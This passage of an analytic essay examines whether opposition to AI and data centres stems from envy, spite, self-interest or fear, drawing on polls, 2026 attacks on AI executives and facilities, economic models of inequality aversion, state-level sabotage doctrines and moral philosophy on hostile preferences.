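The rapid rise in opposition also counts against spite or inequality aversion as its main cause, because such fairly general attitudes are unlikely to have become much more common in a few months. News about tech companies' profits could have brought out existing resentment, but news about electricity bills and water use could have produced the same rise without it. Route Fifty describes strong opposition as mainly American for now, with people in Nigeria, Vietnam and India strongly in favour of building more data centres. A general dislike of other people's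 gains would probably not be limited to one country, although people elsewhere may expect a larger share of the gains.

### Separating the motives

Pollsters could distinguish the motives by changing one part of a proposal at a time. Promises that the company will cover local costs, like those in Chalfant's report, do not separate the motives well because they help residents and also reduce the company's profit. Self-interested, envious and spiteful people should all welcome such promises. The table shows three changes that would give clearer results.

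| Motive | The government, instead of the company, covers local costs | The company's profit doubles, with no other change | The profits go to people poorer than the respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Little difference, apart from taxes | No difference | No difference |
| Sense of unfairness | More opposition if this seems an undeserved subsidy | More opposition if the extra profit seems undeserved | Less opposition if they seem more deserving |
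| Envy | More opposition | More opposition | Objection to the profits disappears |
| Spite | More opposition | More opposition | Objection to the profits remains |

The predictions for spite assume that it extends to anyone who gains, but some people may want to harm only tech companies or their owners. Their answers in the last column would look like envy, so to tell the two apart, the pollster would need to compare a tech company with another business of the same size and profit. Inequality-averse people who were behind would also answer much like envious people.

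The existing polls are most consistent with self-interest and a sense of unfairness. The reasons people give, the modest median price and the response to commitments all suggest that most opponents want to avoid a loss or get a better deal. There could still be a spiteful minority as large as those found in laboratory experiments. If 5 percent of respondents simply wanted AI companies to lose, they would be very hard to detect in a poll where 71 percent were opposed for other reasons.

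### Giving up one's own gains

None of these surveys asked people whether they would give up their own gains from AI to stop others from gaining more. A smaller survey may have asked this, but without answers to the question we can't estimate how many people think AI should not exist unless everyone shares its gains. Support for sharing the gains is not evidence of that view, because people may want a share and still prefer an unequal future with AI to one without it.

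A direct question would have to fix what the respondent gets. For example, people could choose between a future in which AI brings every household an extra $5,000 a year and makes the owners of AI companies far richer, and a future in which nobody gains anything. Pollsters could vary the owners' gains at random between respondents. If more people refused when the owners gained more, they would be reacting to the owners' gains, since their own $5,000 would be the same. Refusing in a survey would not lose respondents any money, so some people might refuse there but accept if the money were real.

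The question would also have to state that respondents would keep their jobs, since many workers in Jacobs's survey would not give theirs up even for more than their full pay. Respondents would also have to believe that they would receive the $5,000. Sagatelova and Becker's participants did not trust companies or the government to deliver promised benefits, and someone who shares that distrust could refuse the richer future simply because they expected to get nothing from it.

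## Attacks, threats and workplace sabotage aimed at AI

Attacks on AI companies may be useful evidence about spite because attackers, unlike survey respondents, risk years in prison and so must have strong motives. Several attacks took place in 2026, but there is no clear case of someone acting just to make rich people poorer. In the best-documented attack, the stated aim was to prevent human extinction. Those responsible for the others have explained little or nothing.

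### Fear of extinction

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It started a small fire on a gate but injured nobody. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he travelled to the city to kill Altman, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

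Police found him carrying a document called "Your Last Warning", in which he allegedly called for the killing of AI executives and their investors and asked others to join him. He also wrote about "our impending extinction", according to court papers quoted by Fortune (2026). The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing from a security research group, describes how he moved online from an interest in AI safety to a belief that AI threatened human existence, and then to endorsing martyrdom.

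If he meant what he wrote, envy is a poor explanation, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone, including its owners, is trying to prevent a loss that all would share. His reasoning is closer to that of the players in Abbink and de Haan's first-strike game, who struck because they feared an attack. Even a tiny chance of everyone dying can seem reason enough to strike. But this reasoning only works if the strike removes the danger, as it did in the game. Killing one executive would leave OpenAI and all its competitors in business.

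The document ended with a letter telling the executive that if he survived, he should take it as a sign "to redeem yourself". This fits punishment better than spite, as Watson and colleagues distinguish them, because a punisher wants the target to behave differently afterwards.

GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that Moreno-Gama reportedly took inspiration from Luigi Mangione, who is charged with killing the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. Months before the attack, Moreno-Gama had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" CEOs. Health insurance has nothing to do with extinction, so he may also have been hostile to powerful executives in general. That could explain why he listed investors, although they also fund the technology he feared.

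His lawyer has said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If so, his beliefs about AI may explain his choice of target better than they explain why he turned to violence.

He once belonged to a group that wants to pause AI development, but it and many others critical of AI have distanced themselves from the attack. The Institute for Family Studies' *The AI Backlash Turns Violent* (2026) observes that groups worried about extinction have spent more than two decades almost entirely on technical research and policy proposals.

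### Opposition to a local data centre

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home but unhurt. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) describes opposition to data centres as widespread in the county, but this was the first time it had turned violent.

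Mirror Indy (2026) reported that Gibson had supported a data centre in a neighbourhood that includes his district, despite his constituents' opposition, and that officials had approved the rezoning the week before. Police had made no arrests when The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* covered the case.

The note's writer stated what they opposed but gave no reason. They may have wanted to protect the neighbourhood, keep electricity bills down or punish a councillor for ignoring residents. The timing suggests anger at the rezoning decision, which is consistent with all three motives. Envy of the people who would own the data centre seems less likely, since Gibson was not one of them.

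Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, reported that officials elsewhere have also received threats and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. Martindale (2026), in *Over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers*, put the number of US arrests at almost 40 by August. We shouldn't count these arrests as attacks, because Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*, describes people arrested for protesting or for defying local leaders at meetings, neither of which requires violence or threats.

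### Attacks without a known motive

Two days after the fire at Altman's home, police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, over gunfire nearby. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (2026) that authorities attributed only the fire to hatred of AI. The Institute for Family Studies article called both incidents "apparent assassination attempts", but its description of the gunfire was a guess about motive.

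On the night of 15 September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026), this happened hours before an AI conference that Mila had helped organise. Vandals also damaged an AI company's building nearby. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman and later released her without conditions.

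The police described only broken windows and graffiti, though Wilkins writes that the vandals "ransacked" the offices. He also presents them as people whom elected officials had ignored, which may be right, but no known statement from the group supports it. One slogan on the walls, "burn the data centers", named a target without giving a reason, as did the note in Indianapolis. The group may have chosen the date to get attention before the conference. A research institute was an odd target if they wanted to hurt the people getting rich from AI, though the company next on their route fits that motive better.

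### Threats and resentment of wealth

Inequality is a more prominent theme in what people write online. The Soufan Center examined anti-AI posts on social media, partly by hand and partly with software. Much of the commentary expressed a belief that AI would concentrate wealth among a few dozen people. Other posts concerned electricity prices, the environment, lost jobs and officials who seemed not to care. A small but growing number were violent, and the most common threat was to sabotage data centres. In an earlier briefing, The Soufan Center (2025) had linked such threats to people's fear of losing their livelihoods to automation.

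This is the most direct evidence we have of a link between concern about inequality and hostility to AI, but it is weak. The briefing doesn't report how often each theme appeared, or establish that the people who complained about wealth also made threats. Some may have objected more to the power that comes with great wealth than to the inequality itself.

The choice of target may also indicate motive. Players in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment mostly burned the richest player's money, so if envy drives anger about AI, that anger should likewise be directed at AI's owners. But The Soufan Center found that local officials were often the target of abuse over data centres. In Aragon, Spain, where Amazon and Microsoft are building data centres, people seemed angrier with their elected officials than with the companies. This suggests that they mainly resent being ignored by those who are supposed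 to represent them.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, whose study the briefing summarises, expects anger at executives to shift to local officials as executives increase their security. If he is right, attacks on officials could still come from resentment of the rich, and we could infer little about the motive from the target.

In Germany, a far-left group called Vulkangruppe sabotaged a Tesla factory out of opposition to Elon Musk, according to Tech Policy Press. This comes closer to an attack on someone for being rich, but the group called Musk a "techno-fascist", so its stated objection was to his politics. The factory also makes cars rather than AI.

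### Refusing to use AI at work

Claims that employees sabotage AI come largely from companies that sell it. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, reported in 2025 that 31 percent of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, for example by refusing to use AI tools or their output. That could include employees who find the output poor, fear training their own replacements or prefer the old way of working. Writer also has a commercial interest in calling this sabotage, since customers disappointed with their results might otherwise blame the software.

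Employees who quietly make an AI project less successful may mean no harm by it. Almog's freelancers followed AI recommendations less when evaluators were watching because they wanted to protect their own ratings, though an employer might have called this sabotage. To detect spite, a survey would have to ask whether employees would give up some of their own pay to make the project fail, and whether they would still do so if their jobs were safe.

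The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, are the usual comparison for people who resist AI. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), described much of this machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Workers destroyed an employer's machines to pressure him over wages and conditions, and many had no particular objection to machinery. In Nottinghamshire, knitters singled out employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods. In a money-burning game this would look like spite, since workers gained nothing directly from a broken machine, but they hoped to gain from the settlement afterwards. The way to tell such people from spiteful ones is to see whether they stop once they get better terms.

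### Why a few cases reveal little about motives in general

Attackers are a tiny and unusual part of the opposition. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 61 percent of American adults opposed a local data centre, which equates to roughly 160 million people. Martindale's figure, which includes even people arrested at meetings or protests, is about one arrest for every four million opponents. GNET points out that executives and researchers have been targets since at least the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, but that few such attacks have been lethal.

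With so few cases, it would be hard to learn whether spite makes people more likely to attack, even if we knew every attacker's motive. Suppose that 5 percent of opponents are spiteful and that spiteful people are ten times as likely as others to attack. Spiteful people would then make up only about a third of attackers, or 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95). To tell whether that share was high, a researcher would need to compare it with the share of peaceful opponents who are spiteful, which nobody seems to have measured.

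The reasons attackers give are also unreliable. Someone who resents rich people might prefer to write about saving humanity because it sounds better. Attackers who believe they are serving a cause are probably more likely to give reasons at all than those who just want to do damage, because they want others to know about the cause. Case reports may therefore make spite look rarer than it is.

Claims about what drives people to violence also lack a comparison. Abrams, a researcher who has written about anti-technology extremism, argues that discussion of AI should rest on facts rather than fear if we want to avoid more attacks. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a concern that talk of AI as inevitable creates desperation. Both explanations are plausible, but millions of people hear fearful talk about AI and talk of its inevitability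 without attacking anyone. Abrams also accepts that AI leaders must be open about the risks, so the advice concerns the tone and accuracy of what they say.

### Do people think such attacks are justified?

There seems to be no published poll on whether attacks on AI companies or data centres are justified. The nearest polls concern other targets. *Killing With Applause* (2024), by the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online threats, reports that about 44 percent of Americans surveyed did not agree that the December 2024 murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive was "not at all justified". Members of the institute later wrote in City Journal that nearly a third of Americans in another survey saw some justification for murdering public figures such as Donald Trump or Elon Musk.

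These figures probably overstate support for murder, because they include everyone who chose anything above the lowest answer. Someone who calls a killing slightly justified may only mean that they understand why people are angry with health insurers. Blunter questions get lower numbers. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech poll results*, 5 percent said it is sometimes justified for politicians to call for violence against their enemies, 84 percent said never and 11 percent were unsure. YouGov asked about a different issue, though, so we can't attribute the whole difference to wording. The institute's sampling is also a concern, because Fox News describes one of its later surveys as "nonprobability-based", meaning that the respondents were not a random sample.

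Acceptance of violence also depends on the circumstances people have in mind. In the Harvard Youth Poll (2025), 39 percent of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one situation, but only 10 percent did so in three or more. The highest reported share for any single situation was 28 percent, for a government that violates individual rights. Someone who believes that AI companies threaten everyone's rights or lives could accept violence against them for the same reason, even without disliking inequality.

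These attitudes are not clearly linked to envy, either. The Harvard pollsters linked them to emotional and economic strain much more than to political identity. Economic strain could include resentment of richer people, but it could equally mean worry about paying the rent. Gallup found that 45 percent of men under 30 who often or always felt lonely thought political violence was sometimes acceptable, compared with 25 percent of equally lonely women of the same age. In NCRI's survey, the strongest predictors of justifying the killing were authoritarian tendencies, a feeling of having little control over one's life, and social media use.

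Some people may welcome destruction regardless of who suffers. The political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux call this a "need for chaos", a wish to tear down the existing order in the hope of gaining status. In eight studies of Americans, they found that it strongly predicted willingness to share hostile political rumours, even after allowing for party loyalty. They think it develops when people who care a lot about status feel marginalised.

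A need for chaos differs from spite because the destruction is a means to a better position. It also differs from inequality aversion because someone with this need wants to rise and may be quite happy with a large gap once they are better off than others. There seems to be no study of how it relates to attitudes to AI. The relationship is hard to predict, because a person who wants upheaval might support attacks on data centres or might want AI to advance as recklessly as possible. A survey could ask about both.

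### Most opposition is lawful

Lawful opponents have stopped far more data centres than attackers have. Local opposition blocked or delayed 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and developers cancelled a record 20 more in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Data Center Watch, quoted by Entrepreneur. By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups were active in 42 states. In a town of 12,000 near St. Louis, voters removed every incumbent on the town council after it approved a data centre (Fortune, 2026).

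A spiteful person can vote, sign petitions and speak at council meetings like anyone else, and these lawful methods can cost a company money with much less effort and risk than breaking the law. But most campaigns make specific complaints about noise, water or bills, and a company can find out how sincere the complaints are by fixing the problem.

Calling opponents spiteful is convenient for a developer because it implies that no concession would satisfy them. After the attack on his home, Altman instead wrote that he empathised with anti-technology sentiments and that "clearly technology isn't always good for everyone", while asking people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

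Even if an opponent acts out of spite, the motive has no bearing on whether the complaint is true. If a data centre would raise a town's electricity bills, it would do so even if the person pointing this out simply hated the company. Officials who dismiss such complaints as envy may also make matters worse, because much of the anger The Soufan Center found online came from people who felt that nobody in authority was listening.

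## When a person would refuse a richer but more unequal future

The models of envy and spite predict who would turn down their own gains from AI because others would gain far more. Suppose a citizen and the owner of an AI company each have 1 unit of money today. If the owner builds advanced AI, the citizen will have 3 and the owner 100. Someone who cares only about their own money will accept this, but someone with an all-or-nothing position, who thinks the gains should go to everyone or the technology should not exist, would rather keep today's 1 each.

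### A little envy is enough

In the two-person Fehr–Schmidt formula, today's world is worth 1 to the citizen, because there is no gap. The world with AI is worth 3 − 97a, where a is the citizen's envy weight. The citizen refuses the world with AI if a is greater than 2/97, or about 0.02. If a is greater than 3/97, or about 0.03, that world is worth less than zero, and the citizen would rather both people had nothing.

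These weights are tiny. Someone with an a of 0.03 would not pay 1 to destroy 5 of a richer stranger's money, or even 30. If Fehr and Schmidt's assumed spread of weights were right, seven people in ten would refuse AI in this example, and the same seven would prefer that both had nothing. Charness and Grosskopf's experiment suggests a much lower figure, since only 12 percent of their subjects made a choice that required a weight of about 0.04. We can't tell from the formula alone which figure is closer to the truth.

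The owner never refuses in this model. Being 97 ahead makes the world with AI worth 97b less to the owner, but since b is below 1, that world is still worth more than 3 to them.

### Whom people compare themselves with

For larger groups, Fehr and Schmidt add up the amounts by which other people are ahead and divide by the number of other people, so that inequality does not matter more just because there are more players. Suppose owners make up 1 percent of the population and have 100 each, while everyone else has 3. Other people are then only 0.97 ahead of the citizen on average, so the citizen refuses if a is greater than 2/0.97, or about 2.

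So the prediction depends heavily on how many of the people a citizen compares themselves with are owners.

| Owners in the comparison group | Citizen refuses if a is above | Share who would refuse, on the assumed weights |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 70% |
| 10 in 100 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 3 in 100 | 0.69 | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.06 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20.6 | 0% |

Fehr and Schmidt expect people's comparison groups to depend on the social context, how noticeable others are and how socially close they are. They cite a study by Clark and Oswald of about 10,000 British people, who were less satisfied with their jobs if people with similar characteristics typically earned more. If people compare themselves mainly with others like them, few would refuse AI because of its owners' wealth. But news coverage could make a few AI billionaires very noticeable, and on this model that could turn people against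 AI even if no one's income changed.

### Gaps larger than any experiment has tested

The formula is linear, so each extra unit of inequality hurts as much as the one before. Fehr and Schmidt chose this form for simplicity and accept that it may not be fully realistic. Oddly, it implies that anyone with any envy would refuse a threefold gain if the owner became rich enough. The citizen refuses whenever the owner would get more than 3 + 2/a, so even someone with an a of 0.01 would refuse if the owner got more than 203.

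People may instead think in proportions. If we replace both the citizen's money and the gap with logarithms, the citizen refuses only when a is greater than ln 3 / ln(100/3), or about 0.31, which is 15 times the threshold in the linear version. Nobody has tested either version on gaps this large.

The linear formula also implies that people will insist on the same share of £10,000 as of £10. Early ultimatum experiments with large sums, such as the one in Indonesia, seemed to support this, but they included too few very low offers to test it well. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) used much larger sums and a design that produced many low offers. They found that people were less likely to refuse the same proportional offer when more money was at stake, and that refusals approached zero as the stakes rose. The two-person example therefore probably overstates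 how many people would refuse to triple their wealth, although the citizen's share of the gains, 2 out of 101, is also very low.

### Four reasons for the same refusal

A citizen who refuses may be envious, but there are at least three other possible reasons, including spite. A spiteful person who values outcomes at x − sy refuses if s is greater than 2/99, almost the same threshold as for envy. As in the earlier examples, a gain for someone poorer would distinguish envy from spite, because only a spiteful citizen would object to it.

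A person might also refuse such a future because nobody asked for their consent. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay, argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can) without people's consent is a hostile act even if it makes them better off. It compares this to drugging a short-sighted stranger and operating to correct their eyesight. AGI also carries some risk of killing everyone, and even an AGI that did exactly what its creator wanted would impose the creator's values on people who reject them.

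To show how many people might object, the author imagines everyone in the world hearing what an AGI would do and getting a chance, in turn, to shoot the person about to switch it on. The author guesses that this person would be "dead before the hundredth". But even if 99 people in 100 were in favour, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one objector among a hundred people. The thought experiment therefore shows that unanimous consent is out of reach, which is true of almost any large change. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that the same reasoning would have condemned industrialisation, which greatly improved human life.

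A weaker requirement than unanimity is more plausible. *The perpetual technological cage* comes close to an all-or-nothing position, warning that without a global consensus on superintelligence "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't". For this reason, its author signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe and strong public support for building it. These conditions do not require equal shares. A future with 3 for citizens and 100 for owners would meet them if most people approved of it and scientists thought it safe.

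The remaining reason is fear of what the powerful will do with their advantage, which requires no unusual preference. Suppose the owner has a probability p of using this advantage against the citizen, leaving the citizen as badly off as if they had −L. A purely selfish citizen then refuses if p is greater than 2/(3 + L). If the worst outcome is losing all their money, L is zero and p must be above two thirds. But if the citizen could lose their life or freedom and counts this as −97, p only has to be above 2 percent.

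*AGI inequality is an existential threat* is mostly about this fear. Its author argues that once the powerful no longer need other people's labour, they will have no incentive to care about those people and might even let them die. A basic income might not prevent this, because people with no chance of rising could become restless, and someone could exploit the unrest to seize power. The author concludes that a future in which a small elite has taken everything does not count as a future for humanity, but still asks for a plan to share the benefits of AGI rather than a ban.

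### Would the inequality be permanent?

Some people might accept a gap of 97 if their children could close it. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the writer No Set Gauge's argument that they could not. Once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich by working. Everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and the rich stay richer by the same proportion. Governments also have less reason to share wealth, which they do today partly to keep the educated workforce that makes a country strong. No Set Gauge compares the best case to a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

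In the linear model, growth does little to make an envious citizen accept such a world. If both fortunes grow tenfold, the citizen has 30 and the owner 1,000, but the envy weight above which the citizen refuses rises only from 0.02 to 0.03, and it never exceeds 3/97 however much richer both become. In the version with logarithms, the same growth raises the threshold from 0.31 to 0.97. Whether general prosperity would eventually make up for permanent inequality therefore depends on which version is right, and this is probably the most important thing we don't know about the shape of envy.

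The essay also gives eight reasons to doubt that the inequality would last. Several are deliberately close to science fiction, such as billionaires dividing their fortunes among thousands of children. The most practical is that voters who oppose a wealth tax while the economy needs entrepreneurs may support one when faced with immortal billionaires who no longer work. The essay calls this fairly likely. If everyone earned the same return and saved everything, even a 2 percent annual tax on all wealth, paid out equally, would halve the gap between rich and poor, relative to average wealth, in about 34 years.

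This depends on governments keeping enough power to collect the tax. People who refuse because they fear governments will lose that power are making a prediction about politics, so their refusal is not a sign of envy.

### Refusal as a bargaining threat

One citizen's refusal of AI achieves nothing if the owner builds it anyway. A citizen who turns down their share then has 1 instead of 3 and is further behind the owner, which is worse for them whether they are selfish, envious or spiteful. Fehr and Schmidt use the same reasoning to explain a 1997 experiment by Güth and co-authors in which several responders competed to accept one offer. By the last round, 71 percent were willing to accept an offer of zero. Someone who would refuse a low offer as the only responder has no reason to refuse it when another responder will accept it.

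The citizen may instead be able to block the technology, for example through a vote. AI gives the two parties 103 to divide, and blocking it leaves each with 1. A citizen with envy weight a will accept any amount from (1 + 103a)/(1 + 2a) up to an equal split. The minimum is 1 with no envy, and about 26 if a is 0.5, 35 if a is 1 and 46 if a is 4.

Suppose the owner is selfish and knows the spread of weights that Fehr and Schmidt assume, but not this citizen's weight. The owner does best by offering about 35, which nine in ten citizens would accept. Those who accept get more than ten times the original 3. Even citizens with no envy get this much, because the owner can't tell them apart from the others. In the one case in ten where the citizen refuses, both stay at 1 and together lose the 101 that AI would have added.

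A selfish citizen therefore has good reason to pretend to be envious. Someone who says they would rather have no AI than an unequal share may be bargaining, so the statement doesn't prove they would refuse the owner's final offer. The owner can bluff too. If each side publicly insists on at least 60, there is not enough to satisfy both, and both may be unable to back down.

Real spite makes such threats more believable, because a spiteful person does not have to pretend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, which is mainly about how spite could arise in AI systems, describes it as a commitment device. If others believe someone will accept large losses in a conflict, they are more likely to give in, so a reputation for spite can get a person better deals. But actually being spiteful also makes it more likely that the parties end up in conflict instead of reaching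 a deal, since a spiteful party minds mutual losses less and values winning more.

### What a guaranteed share changes

Owners could also promise citizens a fixed share in advance. The table shows the envy weight above which a citizen would still refuse if owners gave up part of their 100 and citizens divided it equally.

| Part of owners' wealth shared | One citizen and one owner | Owners are 1% of the population |
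|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 4.2 |

With one owner and one citizen, sharing 10 percent raises the threshold nearly eightfold, but seven in ten people would still refuse under the assumed weights. If 40 percent were shared, only one in ten would refuse. In the larger population, everyone would accept a 40 percent share because it narrows the gap so much. Each citizen would get only about 0.4 more, which would hardly matter to someone purely selfish.

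A large enough payment can also get a spiteful person to agree, but they would still want the owner to have less. Someone who objects to the process may be satisfied only if they had a say in setting the share. A payment will reassure someone who fears the owner only if it also limits what the owner can do.

The citizen also has to believe the promise, because they lose the power to refuse once the AI exists. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives the example of OpenAI, which originally capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with all further profit going to a non-profit. At the end of 2024, the company announced plans for a different structure. The essay prioritizes pushing AI companies back towards something like the original arrangement. It also suggests making sure governments stay democratic, since they could then tax AI wealth later. In the bargaining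 example, a democratic government would give citizens a way to enforce the deal after they give up their veto.

### Sabotage between states

Few citizens can block a technology, but a powerful state might be able to. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the United States and China could each disable the other's most advanced AI projects, through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. A state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would have to expect rivals to sabotage its project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it could deter both sides from trying.

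Fear motivates this position, although it resembles an all-or-nothing one in which each state denies the other what it lacks itself. If a rival loses control of its superintelligence, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. A state has reason to prevent both outcomes even if it does not mind a rival being richer. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to spare ordinary consumer AI services, and they see the standoff as temporary, lasting until inspections make it safe to continue developing AI. A spiteful state would have no reason to accept either limit.

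*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that other states could consider a bid for superintelligence an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it would be self-defence. This resembles the 2023 essay's argument about aggression, applied to governments. But the state building the AI may see its own project as defensive and the sabotage as the first attack.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rehman and co-authors, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. If success is worth 100 and there is a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage, trying is worthwhile unless it brings additional losses of more than 10. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the project would be expensive and that rivals would respond with increasingly severe measures. Together, these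 could outweigh the expected gain, but then much of the deterrence comes from the risk of a wider conflict.

It is also unclear when a state should act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of Rehman's co-authors, argues that there is no obvious threshold for an attack, that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify war, and that neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a threshold and argue that a vague threat can still deter. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that two states could go to war because each overestimates its own strength. If neither side can reliably tell whether the other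 has crossed a threshold, one could attack by mistake.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains with a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike prevents retaliation, D the damage from retaliation and I the upfront cost. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be above 910 if π is 0.1, but only above about 12 if π is 0.9. Nuclear peace depends on π being low. In a race to AGI, the loser may have no way to retaliate once the winner dominates, so waiting is no longer safe. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their proposal relies on acting first rather than on retaliation. That makes it less like the Cold War than like Abbink and de Haan's first-strike game, in which players usually attacked when both could. Unlike those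 players, however, states can negotiate and inspect each other's projects.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual sabotage would have some benefit, because it would slow both sides down rather than speed them up as a race does. But if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

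Fear could also lead states to agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how severe the dangers must be for pausing to serve their own interests. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would hold without inspections and a threat of force, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A promise to share the gains would also be hard to trust, because the state that won could break it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might eventually help states make binding commitments, but that would come too late to prevent a conflict over who builds it first.

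*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient to rivals' AI instead of restricting their progress. If a state would sabotage a rival out of fear, resilience should reduce the temptation, because a state that can survive being behind has less to gain from striking first. It would not reduce the temptation for a state that simply could not bear to see a rival ahead.

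## Whether a wish that others have less should count morally

Envious and spiteful people can affect the outcome of a vote or a negotiation because they can say no. The moral question of whether their wishes should count is hardest for utilitarians, who think the right policy is the one that produces the greatest total benefit. Many modern utilitarians measure benefit by how far people get what they want, so satisfying a wish that a neighbour should lose money adds to the total, just as satisfying any other wish does.

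### Harsanyi's exclusion

The economist John Harsanyi was a preference utilitarian, but he refused to count wishes that others have less. His essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) starts from what he calls preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. He allows for mistakes by counting what people would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. This already excludes some hostile wishes, such as wanting to see a neighbour ruined because one believes a false rumour about them.

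Harsanyi gives no moral weight to preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when the people who hold them know all the facts. He argues that our moral duties to other people come from general goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help them hurt another out of ill will. In his view, a hostile person still belongs to the moral community, but not "with his whole personality". Only the hostile preferences are excluded, so the same person's wishes for food, health or company count in full.

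Harsanyi's exclusion of hostile wishes matters most when many people share one. Suppose an act of cruelty takes 100 units of benefit from the victim and gives 1 to each spectator. If all gains and losses count, the cruelty is justified once there are more than 100 spectators. On Harsanyi's view, the spectators' gains don't count, so no number of spectators could justify it.

An obvious objection is that Harsanyi has abandoned his own rule. Sen and Williams use "welfarism" for the view that we should judge a state of affairs only by how much welfare or satisfaction it contains. They point out that anyone who gives some satisfied preferences more value than others of equal strength has rejected welfarism, and utilitarianism with it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites as an opponent, kept to the rule. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant delights in the false belief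 that other beings are in torment, and judged it better than an empty universe because the delight is real and nobody is hurt.

Harsanyi can reply that his theory rests on sympathy, and that he counts preferences only because sympathy requires it. But sympathy for a sadist presumably includes some wish for the sadist to be happy, so it is unclear why the sadist's satisfaction should count for nothing instead of being outweighed by the victim's pain. Harsanyi also admits that he has no formal test for which interests are legitimate. This is a problem for "resentment", because a worker whose employer has withheld wages may resent the employer and want them to have less money, and most people would call that a fair complaint.

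Excluding the wish also leaves open whether to count the distress that comes with it. Someone who loses sleep over a neighbour's wealth is still suffering. The economist James Mirrlees, another contributor to the volume, suggests ignoring such effects when the person "could just decide not to be unhappy", but few envious people can do that. Yet if we count the lost sleep as a harm, envy still affects the total.

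### Preferences about what other people get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He would count only personal preferences and exclude external ones. As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises the distinction, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. In an example from Sen and Williams, Mr A would rather not read a certain book, and wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. Only his wish about his own reading is personal.

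Dworkin's reason is that external preferences lead to double counting. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Say that 50 people want to swim, 55 want to see plays, and 10 would use neither. If those 10 support the pool because they admire athletes, it wins by 60 to 55. The theatre-goers lose because fewer people think well of them, which Dworkin considers a failure to treat them as equals. Admiration for the swimmers does the theatre-goers the same harm as contempt for them would, so he excludes generous external preferences as well as hostile ones.

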